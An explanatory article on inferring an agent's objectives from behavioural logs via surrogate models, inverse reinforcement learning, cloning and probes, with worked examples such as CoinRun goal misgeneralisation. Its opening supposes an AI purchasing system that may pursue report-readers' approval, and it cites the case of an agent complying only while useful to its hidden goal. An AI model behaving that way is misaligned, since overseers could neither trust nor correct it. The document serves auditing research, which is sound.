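# Inferring an agent's objectives from a surrogate model fitted to its behaviour

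## Agents, reward functions and models fitted to behaviour

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a chess player, a robot, a foraging animal, or a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. Its objective is what it pursues. Several fields try to recover objectives from recorded behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers and a health economist who studies physicians' treatment decisions. Both have a record of choices and want to infer the preferences that produced it.

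AI systems raise the same problem when their owners keep the internals private. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes from each input). Someone with access to both can search them for traces of a goal, but an outside auditor usually has access to neither. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, point out that most widely deployed language models reveal at most the log-probabilities of a few likely output tokens, and that the Claude and GPT-5 families don't reveal even those to end users.

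Suppose such a system has run a company's purchasing for a month. The auditor has a full log of what the system saw and did, and wants to know whether it pursues low prices or something else, such as the approval of whoever reads the monthly report. One option is to fit a second model, called a surrogate, to the log and study the surrogate, which the auditor can inspect in any way.

### Markov decision processes, policies and trajectories

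The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), by far the most popular model of an observed agent according to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An MDP has five parts. In a maze drawn on a grid, they are:

- a set of states $S$: the cells where the agent can stand;
- a set of actions $A$: up, down, left, right;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$: a step into an open cell succeeds, a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was;
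- a reward function $R(s,a)$, which assigns a number to each state and action: 1 for the step that reaches a door, 0 for everything else;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards that come later.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's total for a run is $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$, with $t$ counting from 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a door the agent reaches on its third move contributes $0.9^2 = 0.81$, and one it reaches on its tenth contributes about 0.39. An agent that maximises this total therefore heads for the nearer door.

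A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "at the first junction, left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2". A trajectory is one recorded run, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$: entrance, left; next cell, up; and so on to the door. Rewards do not appear in it. Kang stresses this omission, since it is what makes the problem an inverse one: ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward and looks for a good policy, while the observer starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. (Many agents see only part of the state. Their policies then depend on what they have observed, and a trajectory may record observations in place of states.)

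Few real agents always take the best action. A common way to allow for this is the soft-optimal policy, which maximises reward plus $\lambda$ times the policy's own entropy, where entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \pi(a \mid s)$, measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. The solution has a simple form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{\sum_{a'} \exp(Q(s,a')/\lambda)}$$

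Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ plus the discounted value of everything that follows, including entropy bonuses. If an agent at a junction can go left or right, and going left is worth 0.5 more, it goes left about 73% of the time at $\lambda = 0.5$, more than 99% at $\lambda = 0.1$, and about 52% at $\lambda = 5$.

Econometricians arrived at the same formula from different assumptions. In their account, the agent always picks the option that is best for it at that moment, but each option carries a random bonus that only the agent can see. Kang proves that the two accounts yield the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories when their scales are matched. An observer therefore cannot tell from a log of behaviour, however long, whether the agent randomises on purpose or responds to unrecorded bonuses. The observer has to assume a behavioural model,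 which is a rule by which an objective produces behaviour. Soft optimality and perfect optimality are two such models.

### From a log to a verdict

The observer first collects trajectories, which already takes some guesswork about the agent. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a project in which three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times in a simulator. The software logged about 90,000 events, each recording a control movement and readings such as airspeed, altitude and compass heading. But a pilot takes a second or more to respond to something sudden, so the readings at the moment of the movement are not the ones that prompted it. The researchers therefore paired each movement with readings from a little earlier, but conceded that they could not know what the real stimulus was.

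Next comes the fitting. In the simplest case the surrogate is itself a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the agent observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it then did. The loss falls as the surrogate assigns more probability to the agent's actual choices. It contains no term for the agent's reasons.

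The observer then trains a detector, which is any classifier or estimator that predicts the agent's objective from the surrogate's outputs, activations or weights. The detector is often a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a variable from a network's activations. Training a detector generally requires labelled examples. Because the objective of the agent under investigation is unknown, these examples must come from other agents whose objectives are known. For example, the observer might train a hundred maze agents to reach doors and a hundred to reach red objects, fit a surrogate to each, and train the detector to tell the two groups of surrogates apart.

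Finally, the observer runs the detector on the surrogate of the unknown agent, gets the answer "doors", and concludes that the agent itself seeks doors. This conclusion is an inference from the surrogate to the agent, since the observer has applied the detector only to the surrogate.

### What can serve as a surrogate

The most direct surrogate is a cloned policy. Behavioural cloning trains a model by supervised learning to predict the agent's action from what the agent observed. The flight project's clones were decision trees, which people can read. One pilot's take-off rule for the elevator amounts to pulling back on the stick once the aircraft has any airspeed, until the nose reaches an elevation of 4, and then levelling the pitch. The rule does not refer to getting airborne. Bain and Sammut remark that cloning can yield working controllers with "no representation of goals". However, hand-written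 code tracked which of the seven stages of the flight the aircraft had reached and switched to the matching rules, so part of the goal structure was outside their clones. A neural network cloned from richer behaviour may represent goals, and researchers have trained probes on such networks to test this.

A second option is to estimate a reward function and treat that as the model of the agent. This is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A common simplification, which Arora and Doshi set out, writes the reward as a weighted sum of features,

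$$R(s,a) = w_1\phi_1(s,a) + \cdots + w_k\phi_k(s,a)$$

In the maze, $\phi_1$ might be 1 at a door and $\phi_2$ might be 1 at a red object, and the observer estimates their weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$. If $w_1$ is large and $w_2$ is small, the detector needs little further work to conclude that the agent is pursuing doors rather than red objects. The hard part is estimating the weights, because this requires a behavioural model and many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

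The remaining candidate is a pretrained model, typically a language model, that receives the agent's transcripts as input. The observer examines its answers or its activations. It is a surrogate in a loose sense, since nobody has fitted it to this agent, and its answers and activations depend on its general training as well as on the transcripts. Chlenski and colleagues study a related setup. They give an open model the same prompts as a closed one and examine how far measurements on the open model carry over to the closed one, so the open model never receives the closed model's output.

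Surrogates also differ in how many agents they cover. A single-agent surrogate learns from the trajectories of one agent. The flight project built a separate autopilot for each of its three pilots because people fly the same plan differently. For example, one pilot holds altitude with the throttle, and another with constant small movements of the elevator. All three pilots had the same assignment, so a difference between two autopilots does not necessarily reflect a difference in objective.

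A population surrogate learns from many agents with different objectives. The standard example is the ToMnet, a network that Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues trained to predict the behaviour of simulated agents in grid worlds (*Machine Theory of Mind*, 2018). One component compresses each past episode from a new agent into a vector, then adds these together to form a character vector that summarises the agent. A second component summarises the episode in progress, and a third combines both summaries with the current state to predict, among other things, the agent's next action. The network had no access to the agents' parameters, reward functions, policies or identities. Its weights encode what the agents in the training population have in common, while the character vector encodes how an individual agent differs from the others. The character vector is therefore the obvious place for a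 detector to look in a population surrogate. A single-agent surrogate has no such vector, and its training data contain no second agent for comparison.

### Three meanings of "objective"

Suppose the detector's output is "this agent seeks doors". That could describe the reward function that the developers used in training, a goal represented inside the agent, or the goal that best predicts what the agent does. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call these the base objective, the mesa-objective and the behavioural objective, respectively. The mesa-objective is the criterion that a trained system uses when it searches among possible outputs or plans, if it does any such search. The behavioural objective is what a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would recover.

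In one example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door happens to be red, and it receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that pursues red things receives the same reward in these mazes as one that pursues doors, so the reward does not favour either during training.

A small addition to the example separates all three meanings. Suppose the agent does represent the goal "reach something red", but its camera has a flaw that makes orange look red. It is now placed in a maze with a blue door, a red box and an orange box. Reaching the blue door would earn the training reward, and reaching the red box would satisfy the represented goal. The agent walks to whichever box is nearer, so an observer who doesn't know about the flaw will predict it best with the goal "reach something red or orange". In the training mazes, the doors were the only red or orange objects, so all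 three goals would have led the agent to the same door.

The goal that best predicts a system's behaviour may not be represented anywhere in the system. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective of a sort, which is to behave like a bottle cap. That description is true but not useful. Attributing a goal is useful when it helps predict behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating beliefs this way. A bear hibernates *as if* it believed that cold makes food scarce, and this description helps people anticipate what bears will do as the climate changes, whether or not bears actually hold that belief. The same reasoning applies to goals.

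Inferring a represented goal from behaviour is harder. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents, and give two reasons for doubting that behaviour alone is enough. An agent that keeps failing to reach a target may have the goal but lack the skill, and an agent with some other goal may do what its developers want for as long as that is useful to it.

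What a detector's output means depends largely on the labels in its training data. If the observer labelled each known agent with its training reward, the detector has learned to predict training rewards. Treating its output as a description of what the agent represents internally also assumes that the known agents came to represent the goals their developers rewarded, which can fail, as the red doors example shows.

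### Inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the older of the two ways to model an agent from its log. Bain and Sammut trace it to work from 1990 and to the first flight simulator study in 1992. Around the same time, a neural network called ALVINN learned to steer a converted Chevy van in under five minutes of training by watching a human driver, Pomerleau reports in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. Cloning maps situations to actions without using a reward, so a clone may not act sensibly in a situation unlike those in the log.

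In 1998, the computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem as finding the reward function that an agent optimises, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. According to Arora and Doshi, Russell had computational models of human and animal behaviour in mind, and also argued that a reward function transfers better than a policy. A slight change in the environment can make a policy useless, but the reward still indicates what to aim for. An observer who wants to know how an agent will act in mazes it has not yet entered therefore has a good reason to want the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Russell had also observed that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not uniquely determine the reward.

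Andrew Ng and Russell's 2000 paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* offers three algorithms. Two assume that the observer knows the agent's entire policy. One of these handles a finite table of states, and the other handles large or infinite state spaces with a reward built from features. The third algorithm works from a finite set of trajectories, which is what an auditor would have. Because many rewards fit the same behaviour, Ng and Russell proposed choosing one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse alternatives. They called this a heuristic, and it does not guarantee that the chosen reward is the agent's own. They said the method could be used to teach a machine a skill or to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

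Success is easy to recognise in the first use. If the cloned pilot lands the aircraft, it hardly matters what the clone contains. The auditor of the purchasing system, who has the second use in mind, has no such test, because a surrogate could predict every order in the log and still differ from the system in whatever the detector reads. The open question is when the detector's result on the surrogate also holds for the agent, and for which of the three meanings of "objective".

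## How information about a goal reaches the detector

The steps from the agent's goal $G$ to the detector's verdict $\hat{G}$ form a chain, with the policy $\pi$, the trajectories $\tau$ and the surrogate $M$ in between:

$$G \to \pi \to \tau \to M \to \hat{G}$$

Each item depends on the one before it, and otherwise only on things unrelated to this agent's goal, such as the layout of the mazes or the random seed of a training run. Information theory sets a limit on any such chain. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$, and the data-processing inequality says that it never grows along the chain:

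$$I(G;\hat{G}) \le I(G;M) \le I(G;\tau) \le I(G;\pi)$$

If an agent is equally likely to seek doors or red objects, the observer starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the log carries 0.3 bits about which it is, the verdict carries at most 0.3 bits, however large the surrogate and however good the probe. Labelled agents don't raise this limit. They teach the detector what door-seeking looks like and how common it is, but their logs are not evidence about which goal this particular agent has. (The chain does break if the surrogate has another source, as when a pretrained language model has read the developer's description of the agent.)

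### Why fitting a surrogate can still help

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract, and most detectors are weak. Suppose each maze has one junction, with a door on one side and a red box on the other, placed at random. For each run, the observer records the door's side and the agent's move, coding left as −1 and right as +1. The two numbers always match if the agent is seeking the door and never match if it is seeking the red box, so a single run is enough to identify the goal. Yet neither number is informative alone, and a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) on the pair minimises its loss by outputting 50% every time.

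Now suppose the observer clones the agent from a few dozen runs and looks up the clone's probability of going left when the door is on the left. That probability is close to 1 if the agent seeks doors and close to 0 if it seeks red objects, so a single threshold separates the two cases.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that captures the difference. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader can use, and write

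$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average log-loss that any predictor in the family can reach given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest it can reach without $X$. For logistic regression on the two maze numbers, this usable information is zero, although the mutual information is a full bit. Xu and colleagues' own example is an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text does but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Usable information can therefore grow with computation. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains, a computed feature only makes existing information easier to use.

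Fitted policies have this advantage in practice too: in Elhadad (2026), in *GRAIL*, they recognise goals that methods assuming optimal behaviour miss.

A surrogate with limited computing power can also learn structure that the agent lacks. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses Conway's Game of Life, in which a few simple rules update a grid of cells. An observer with unlimited computing power would predict the grid by running the rules. A limited observer predicts better by learning about the objects that emerge, such as small patterns that travel across the grid, so its model can be more complex than the process that generated the data. Similarly, a surrogate might represent "heading for the door" to summarise the behaviour of an agent that only follows walls. The detector would then find a goal that helps predict the agent but that the agent doesn't have.

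### How often the goals lead to different behaviour

How much the log contains depends on how often the candidate goals would make the agent act differently. Take two equally likely goals that lead to different behaviour in a fraction $q$ of episodes and to identical behaviour in the rest. Assume that the agent makes no mistakes, that the episodes are independent, and that the observer knows what each goal would lead to. One distinguishing episode then settles the question. The chance that $n$ episodes include none is $(1-q)^n$, and in that case the observer can only guess, with a 50% chance of being right. The best possible accuracy is therefore

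$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^n$$

| Fraction of episodes that distinguish the goals ($q$) | 10 episodes | 100 episodes | 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 55% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001 | 50.5% | 55% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The mutual information between the goal and the log is $1-(1-q)^n$ bits, or about 0.63 bits for $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$. For $q = 0$ it is zero, and more recordings of the same kind never help. (Rewards that differ but always produce the same behaviour have $q = 0$ in every environment.)

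Real logs are usually less informative than the formula suggests. A hundred runs through the same maze are no more informative than one if the agent always acts the same way there. If the agent makes mistakes, a distinguishing episode only shifts the odds. For example, if the agent goes to its preferred object 73% of the time, one such episode gives odds of about 2.7 to 1.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiments on goals that cannot be told apart in the training levels use a simple video game, CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced the game to test whether trained agents can handle new levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which provides the only reward. In every level, getting the coin is therefore the same as reaching the right-hand end.

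Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new surroundings keeps its skills but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. An observer with a million recordings from the training levels could not have told a coin-seeker from an agent that runs right, since $q = 0$ for that pair of goals. The agent's training rewards didn't distinguish the two goals either, and Langosco and colleagues draw this parallel with inverse reinforcement learning.

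Moving the coin did not show whether the agent was trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. The researchers made that wall permeable, and the agent passed through it all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right" over "move to the wall". They also examined the agent's critic, a separate component that estimated future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The training reward was for reaching the coin, so the reward, the critic and the behaviour each indicated a different goal.

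Later experiments varied how much the training levels revealed about the goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and the resulting agent could cope with a coin anywhere in the level.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) showed in *CoinRun* how easily a log that records only whether the agent got the coin can mislead. On 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, a baseline that simply kept moving and jumping to the right collected the coin 55.50% of the time, so a standard agent's rate of 59.13% is weak evidence of coin-seeking. An agent that they trained to go for the coin collected it 71.70% of the time. At these rates, seeing an agent collect one coin shifts even odds between "coin"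 and "right" only to about 55:45. Footage of an agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it is much stronger evidence, but such a log omits it.

Their coin-seeking agent also needed one bit of information from a person. An algorithm compared the training levels with unlabelled images from new levels and proposed two rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The person chose between them. Without that choice, an agent that pursued the average of the two rewards got the coin 65.42% of the time.

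*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of training levels must distinguish the intended goal from a similar one. In one game, a mouse is rewarded for reaching cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of levels. The threshold was similar in a second game and only about 1% in a third. Training that concentrates on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score did better, and 1% was enough in the cheese game.

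By the formula above, if 1% of episodes distinguish the goals, an ideal observer needs about 230 episodes to reach 95% accuracy. Rare levels can therefore be enough for an observer to identify a goal but too few to teach it to the agent. A label based on the training reward would then be "cheese" even though the mouse heads for the corner.

### Accuracy that comes from the prior

A detector can also score well without any evidence about the individual agent. If 90% of the labelled agents seek doors, a detector that always answers "doors" is right 90% of the time on agents from the same population, but its answer gives no information about any particular one.

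If a fraction $p \geq 1/2$ of agents pursue the more common goal, the best accuracy becomes $1-(1-p)(1-q)^n$. For $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this is 96%, compared with 82% when the two goals are equally common. But the log is no more informative than before, and the detector still misses 37% of the agents with the rarer goal. Averaging the accuracy on door-seekers with the accuracy on red-seekers gives 82% again.

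Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, report accuracy with and without evidence from the current walk for simulated pedestrians who each walk to one of 24 destinations. Picking a destination at random would be right about 4% of the time. Picking the pedestrian's most frequent past destination is right 12.3% of the time, however much of the current walk the observer has seen. With a Bayesian method that also scores how well each destination explains the path so far, evidence from the current walk raises accuracy from 12.3% to 34.8% at the halfway point, 67.7% after nine tenths of the path and 93.1% at the end.

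In the same experiments, Doering and colleagues trained a network to infer which destinations each pedestrian believed to be closed, and 76.1% of its answers were right. Answering "open" every time would be right at least 79% of the time, because no pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 destinations were closed. The network did learn something, since its F1 score for closed destinations, which combines the share it finds with how often it is right when it reports one, was 33.3%, compared with zero for always answering "open".

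Priors can be useful. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses many earlier tasks to learn which rewards are plausible, so that a few demonstrations are enough to infer the reward for a new task. But the inferred reward then depends on the earlier tasks as well as on the agent.

This dependence is easy to calculate in the simplest of the ToMnet experiments by Rabinowitz and colleagues. Each agent picked among five actions with its own fixed probabilities, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter $\alpha$. Knowing that distribution is like having already seen each action $\alpha$ times, so after one observed move to the left, the best estimate of the chance of another is $(1+\alpha)/(1+5\alpha)$. This is 96% in a population where each agent nearly always repeats one action ($\alpha = 0.01$) and 25% in a population where agents vary their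 actions more ($\alpha = 3$). The trained networks approximated such estimates, and each predicted best for the kind of agent it had been trained on.

In a later experiment, some agents couldn't see the maze at all, so their behaviour didn't reveal which object they preferred. For these agents, a version of the ToMnet left its estimate of the preferred object at the prior, which is the right response to a lack of evidence. By contrast, Anschel (2026) reports in *WoRD* that classifier-based observers settle on a single goal or become overconfident when given ambiguous partial trajectories.

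### What fitting loses

The surrogate can also lose information that the log contains. Suppose a log has 100 episodes of 20 actions each, and the two goals would lead to different choices in only one of the 2,000 actions. A surrogate that gets only that action wrong is 99.95% accurate but is no help in telling the goals apart. A small network, or one that training pushes towards simple rules, may well treat the action as noise. More episodes help because they contain more such actions, but average accuracy is a poor measure of whether the surrogate has learned them.

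A different problem arises in states that the agent never visited. If the CoinRun agent is cloned from its training levels and the clone is placed in a level with the coin in the middle, nothing in the log determines what the clone does. It may go for the coin because its architecture is sensitive to small bright objects, while the agent runs past it. The detector would then output "coin", which would reflect the clone's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to extend patterns in one way rather than another). *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning* (2024) notes that a clone may fail to distinguish the real causes of an expert's actions from things that merely accompany them.

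Even a surrogate that perfectly fits all the observed behaviour may not predict what the agent will do in new conditions. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works in its current patients. New patients also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. They construct two internal models of the disease that agree on all the existing data but favour opposite treatments for the new patients. A surrogate would still produce a choice for these patients, but the data couldn't show whether the AI would make the same one.

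Fitting several surrogates with different random seeds gives a partial check, because they tend to disagree more in states that the demonstrations don't cover. Agreement among them is weaker evidence, since networks of the same design can share a bias.

The problem gets worse if the observer lets the surrogate act and studies the trajectories it generates. A small error takes the surrogate to a slightly unfamiliar state, where it makes a larger one. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system with a simple expert. Sufficiently varied expert data avoids this exponential growth, and earlier results show that the growth is at most polynomial when actions are discrete. *Mitigating Covariate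 Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) also gives an example in which reducing the loss on states from some other source need not bring the clone's performance closer to the expert's. A detector that reads the surrogate only at recorded states avoids compounding errors, though it still depends on how well the surrogate fits there.

### Questions to test before accepting a verdict

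- Do the candidate goals predict different actions anywhere in the log, and in how many independent episodes?
- Does the surrogate reproduce the agent's actions in those episodes, which the observer should hold out from fitting and score separately?
- On agents whose goals are known, does the detector beat the most common label, and does it do so for each goal separately?
- Does the unknown agent resemble the labelled agents closely enough for their prior to apply, and do their labels describe what they actually pursue?
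- Does the verdict stay the same when the observer refits the surrogate with another seed or another architecture?
- If the verdict depends on states that the agent never visited, can the observer put the agent itself in such a state and compare?

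## Reward functions that produce the same behaviour

Some pairs of reward functions always produce the same behaviour, so no log of the agent's behaviour, however long, can distinguish them. The number of such pairs depends on the behavioural model, and is largest when the model assumes the agent is perfectly optimal.

### Perfectly optimal agents

If the observer assumes only that the agent's policy is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits any log of its behaviour, because every policy earns the same total and is therefore optimal. Cao and colleagues point out that any constant reward has this effect. Ruling out constant rewards helps little, because a non-constant reward can still be built to fit any agent that always acts the same way in a given state, whether it seeks doors or walks in circles. A reward of 1 for the action the agent takes in each state and 0 for all others makes its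 policy the only optimal one.

The agent's actual reward also has many equivalents. Multiplying it by a positive number multiplies every policy's total by the same number, so the best policy stays the best. Potential shaping is less obvious. It adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. Over a whole run, nearly all of these additions cancel:

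$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential-based shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters to the reward for each step, and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. In the sum of discounted rewards, the two terms for each later state cancel. Only the starting state's potential remains, and the agent has no influence over where it starts. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

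Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe the full set of reward functions that share an optimal policy. A reward function belongs to this set if every optimal action in state $s$ has the same value $\Psi(s)$, counting later rewards, and every other action has a lower value. $\Psi$ can be any function of the state, and the other actions can be worse by any amount. An optimal policy therefore shows which actions are best but not by how much. For example, if an agent walks to a door, its policy doesn't show whether turning away would lose it 0.001 or 1,000 units of reward.

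### Soft-optimal agents

An agent that sometimes takes worse actions gives the observer more to work with. If a soft-optimal agent goes left 73% of the time and the observer knows that $\lambda = 0.5$, left must be worth $0.5 \times \log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 0.5, more than right. A constant reward no longer fits such an agent, because it would make the agent choose uniformly at random. (If $\lambda$ is unknown, doubling both $\lambda$ and the reward leaves the policy unchanged.)

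What remains undetermined follows from the soft Bellman equation, which defines the value $V(s)$ of a state for a soft-optimal agent:

$$V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big), \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The expectation is over the next state $s'$. The sum in the first equation is also the denominator of the soft-optimal policy, so the policy simplifies to $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big((Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms gives $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and substituting for $Q$ and rearranging gives the reward:

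$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The observer can estimate $\pi$ and the transition probabilities from the log, but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing $V$ with any function $v$ of the state gives a reward that produces exactly the policy $\pi$. For such a reward, $Q$ equals $\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s)$. Because the probabilities in each state sum to 1, the soft Bellman equation then gives $v(s)$ as the value of the state, and the policy formula gives $\pi$.

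Adding a function $c$ to $v$ adds $c(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[c(s')]$ to the reward. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = -c$, averaged over the next state. If the agent is soft-optimal and both $\lambda$ and the environment are known, its behaviour therefore determines $r(s,a)$ up to such shaping.

Counting gives the same answer. A maze with 100 cells and four actions has 400 rewards, one for each action in each cell. The policy supplies 300 independent probabilities, three per cell, because the four in each cell must sum to one. That leaves 100 free numbers, one value for each cell.

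Econometricians knew this earlier. Kang traces the discussion to John Rust in 1994 and credits the theorem to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for the equivalent model with private random bonuses.

### Being in B or arriving at B

A simple example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move, which always succeed. Let $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. The agent receives a reward of 1 each time it stays in B and 0 otherwise. Shaping with $\Phi(A) = 0$ and $\Phi(B) = 10$ adds $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ to the reward for moving from A to B, $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ to the reward for staying in B, and $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$ to the reward for moving from B to A. It doesn't change the reward for staying in A.

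| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 0 | 9 | 0 | −10 |
| Log-policy reward ($v = 0$) | −1.09 | −0.41 | −0.17 | −1.86 |
| Probability of the action | 33% | 67% | 84% | 16% |

All three rewards produce the probabilities in the last row. The first looks like a reward for time spent in B. The second looks like a reward for arriving in B and a penalty for leaving, with no reward for being there. The third is the logarithm of the policy. Under it, the value of every state is zero, so the agent has no reason to look ahead, and each action's immediate reward accounts for how often the agent takes it.

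The same ambiguity could arise with the purchasing system from the first section. Its developers might reward it every day that a cheap contract is in force, or give it a large reward when it signs one and a penalty when it lets one lapse. With suitable amounts, the system would place the same orders either way.

Two agents trained on the first two rewards could still differ internally. If both became optimal and each had a critic that estimated future reward accurately, the first critic would output 10 in state B and the second would output 0. Cloning copies only the actions, which are identical, so nothing in the training data would lead a clone of the first agent to contain the number 10.

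### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function $f$ that maps each reward to the data it would generate in unlimited quantity. This function divides the set of all rewards into groups, which they call an invariance partition. Two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ belong to the same group when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. With unlimited data, the observer learns only which group contains the agent's reward.

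| Unlimited data | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy, including all tied actions | The value of each state, and how much worse the other actions are |
| A soft-optimal policy | Potential shaping, and how a reward divides among possible next states |
| Trajectories of a soft-optimal agent | The same, plus all rewards that the agent cannot reach |
| Trajectories of an optimal agent | The same as for the optimal policy, plus most of the rewards in states it does not visit |

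A use of the inferred reward can also be written as a function $g$ of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if $g(R_1) = g(R_2)$ whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, because every reward in the group then gives the same answer.

Predicting behaviour and comparing policies in the original environment both pass this test. An agent that starts in A earns a total of 9 under the original reward if it moves to B and stays there, and 0 if it stays in A. Under the log-policy reward the totals are −1.94 and −10.94, so the difference is still 9. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that the two rewards give the same difference for any two policies, so an observer who only wants to rank policies can use the logarithm of a cloned policy as the reward.

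An observer could fit any of the three rewards to the same log, but they produce different behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose someone locks the door between A and B, so that an agent in A stays there whichever action it chooses. Under the original reward, both actions are now worth the same, and the agent tries the door half the time. The shaped reward still gives 9 for choosing "move", so the agent tries the door more than 99.9% of the time. With the log-policy reward, it tries the door 67% of the time.

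The shaped reward could instead be given for arriving in B. A failed attempt would then receive nothing, and the shaped reward would lead to the same behaviour as the original even with the door locked. The 1999 theorem covers this case, where the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. But the original log contains no failed attempts, so we cannot tell from it whether the agent is rewarded for trying or for arriving.

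Rewards that depend on the next state create another ambiguity, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same average as a reward of 10 for the first and −8 for the second, so the agent behaves the same. If the first state becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1 and 8.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, any set of average rewards under the new probabilities can be produced by some reward function that keeps the same averages under the old ones. This ambiguity doesn't arise if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Watching the agent act in more than one environment can remove much of it.

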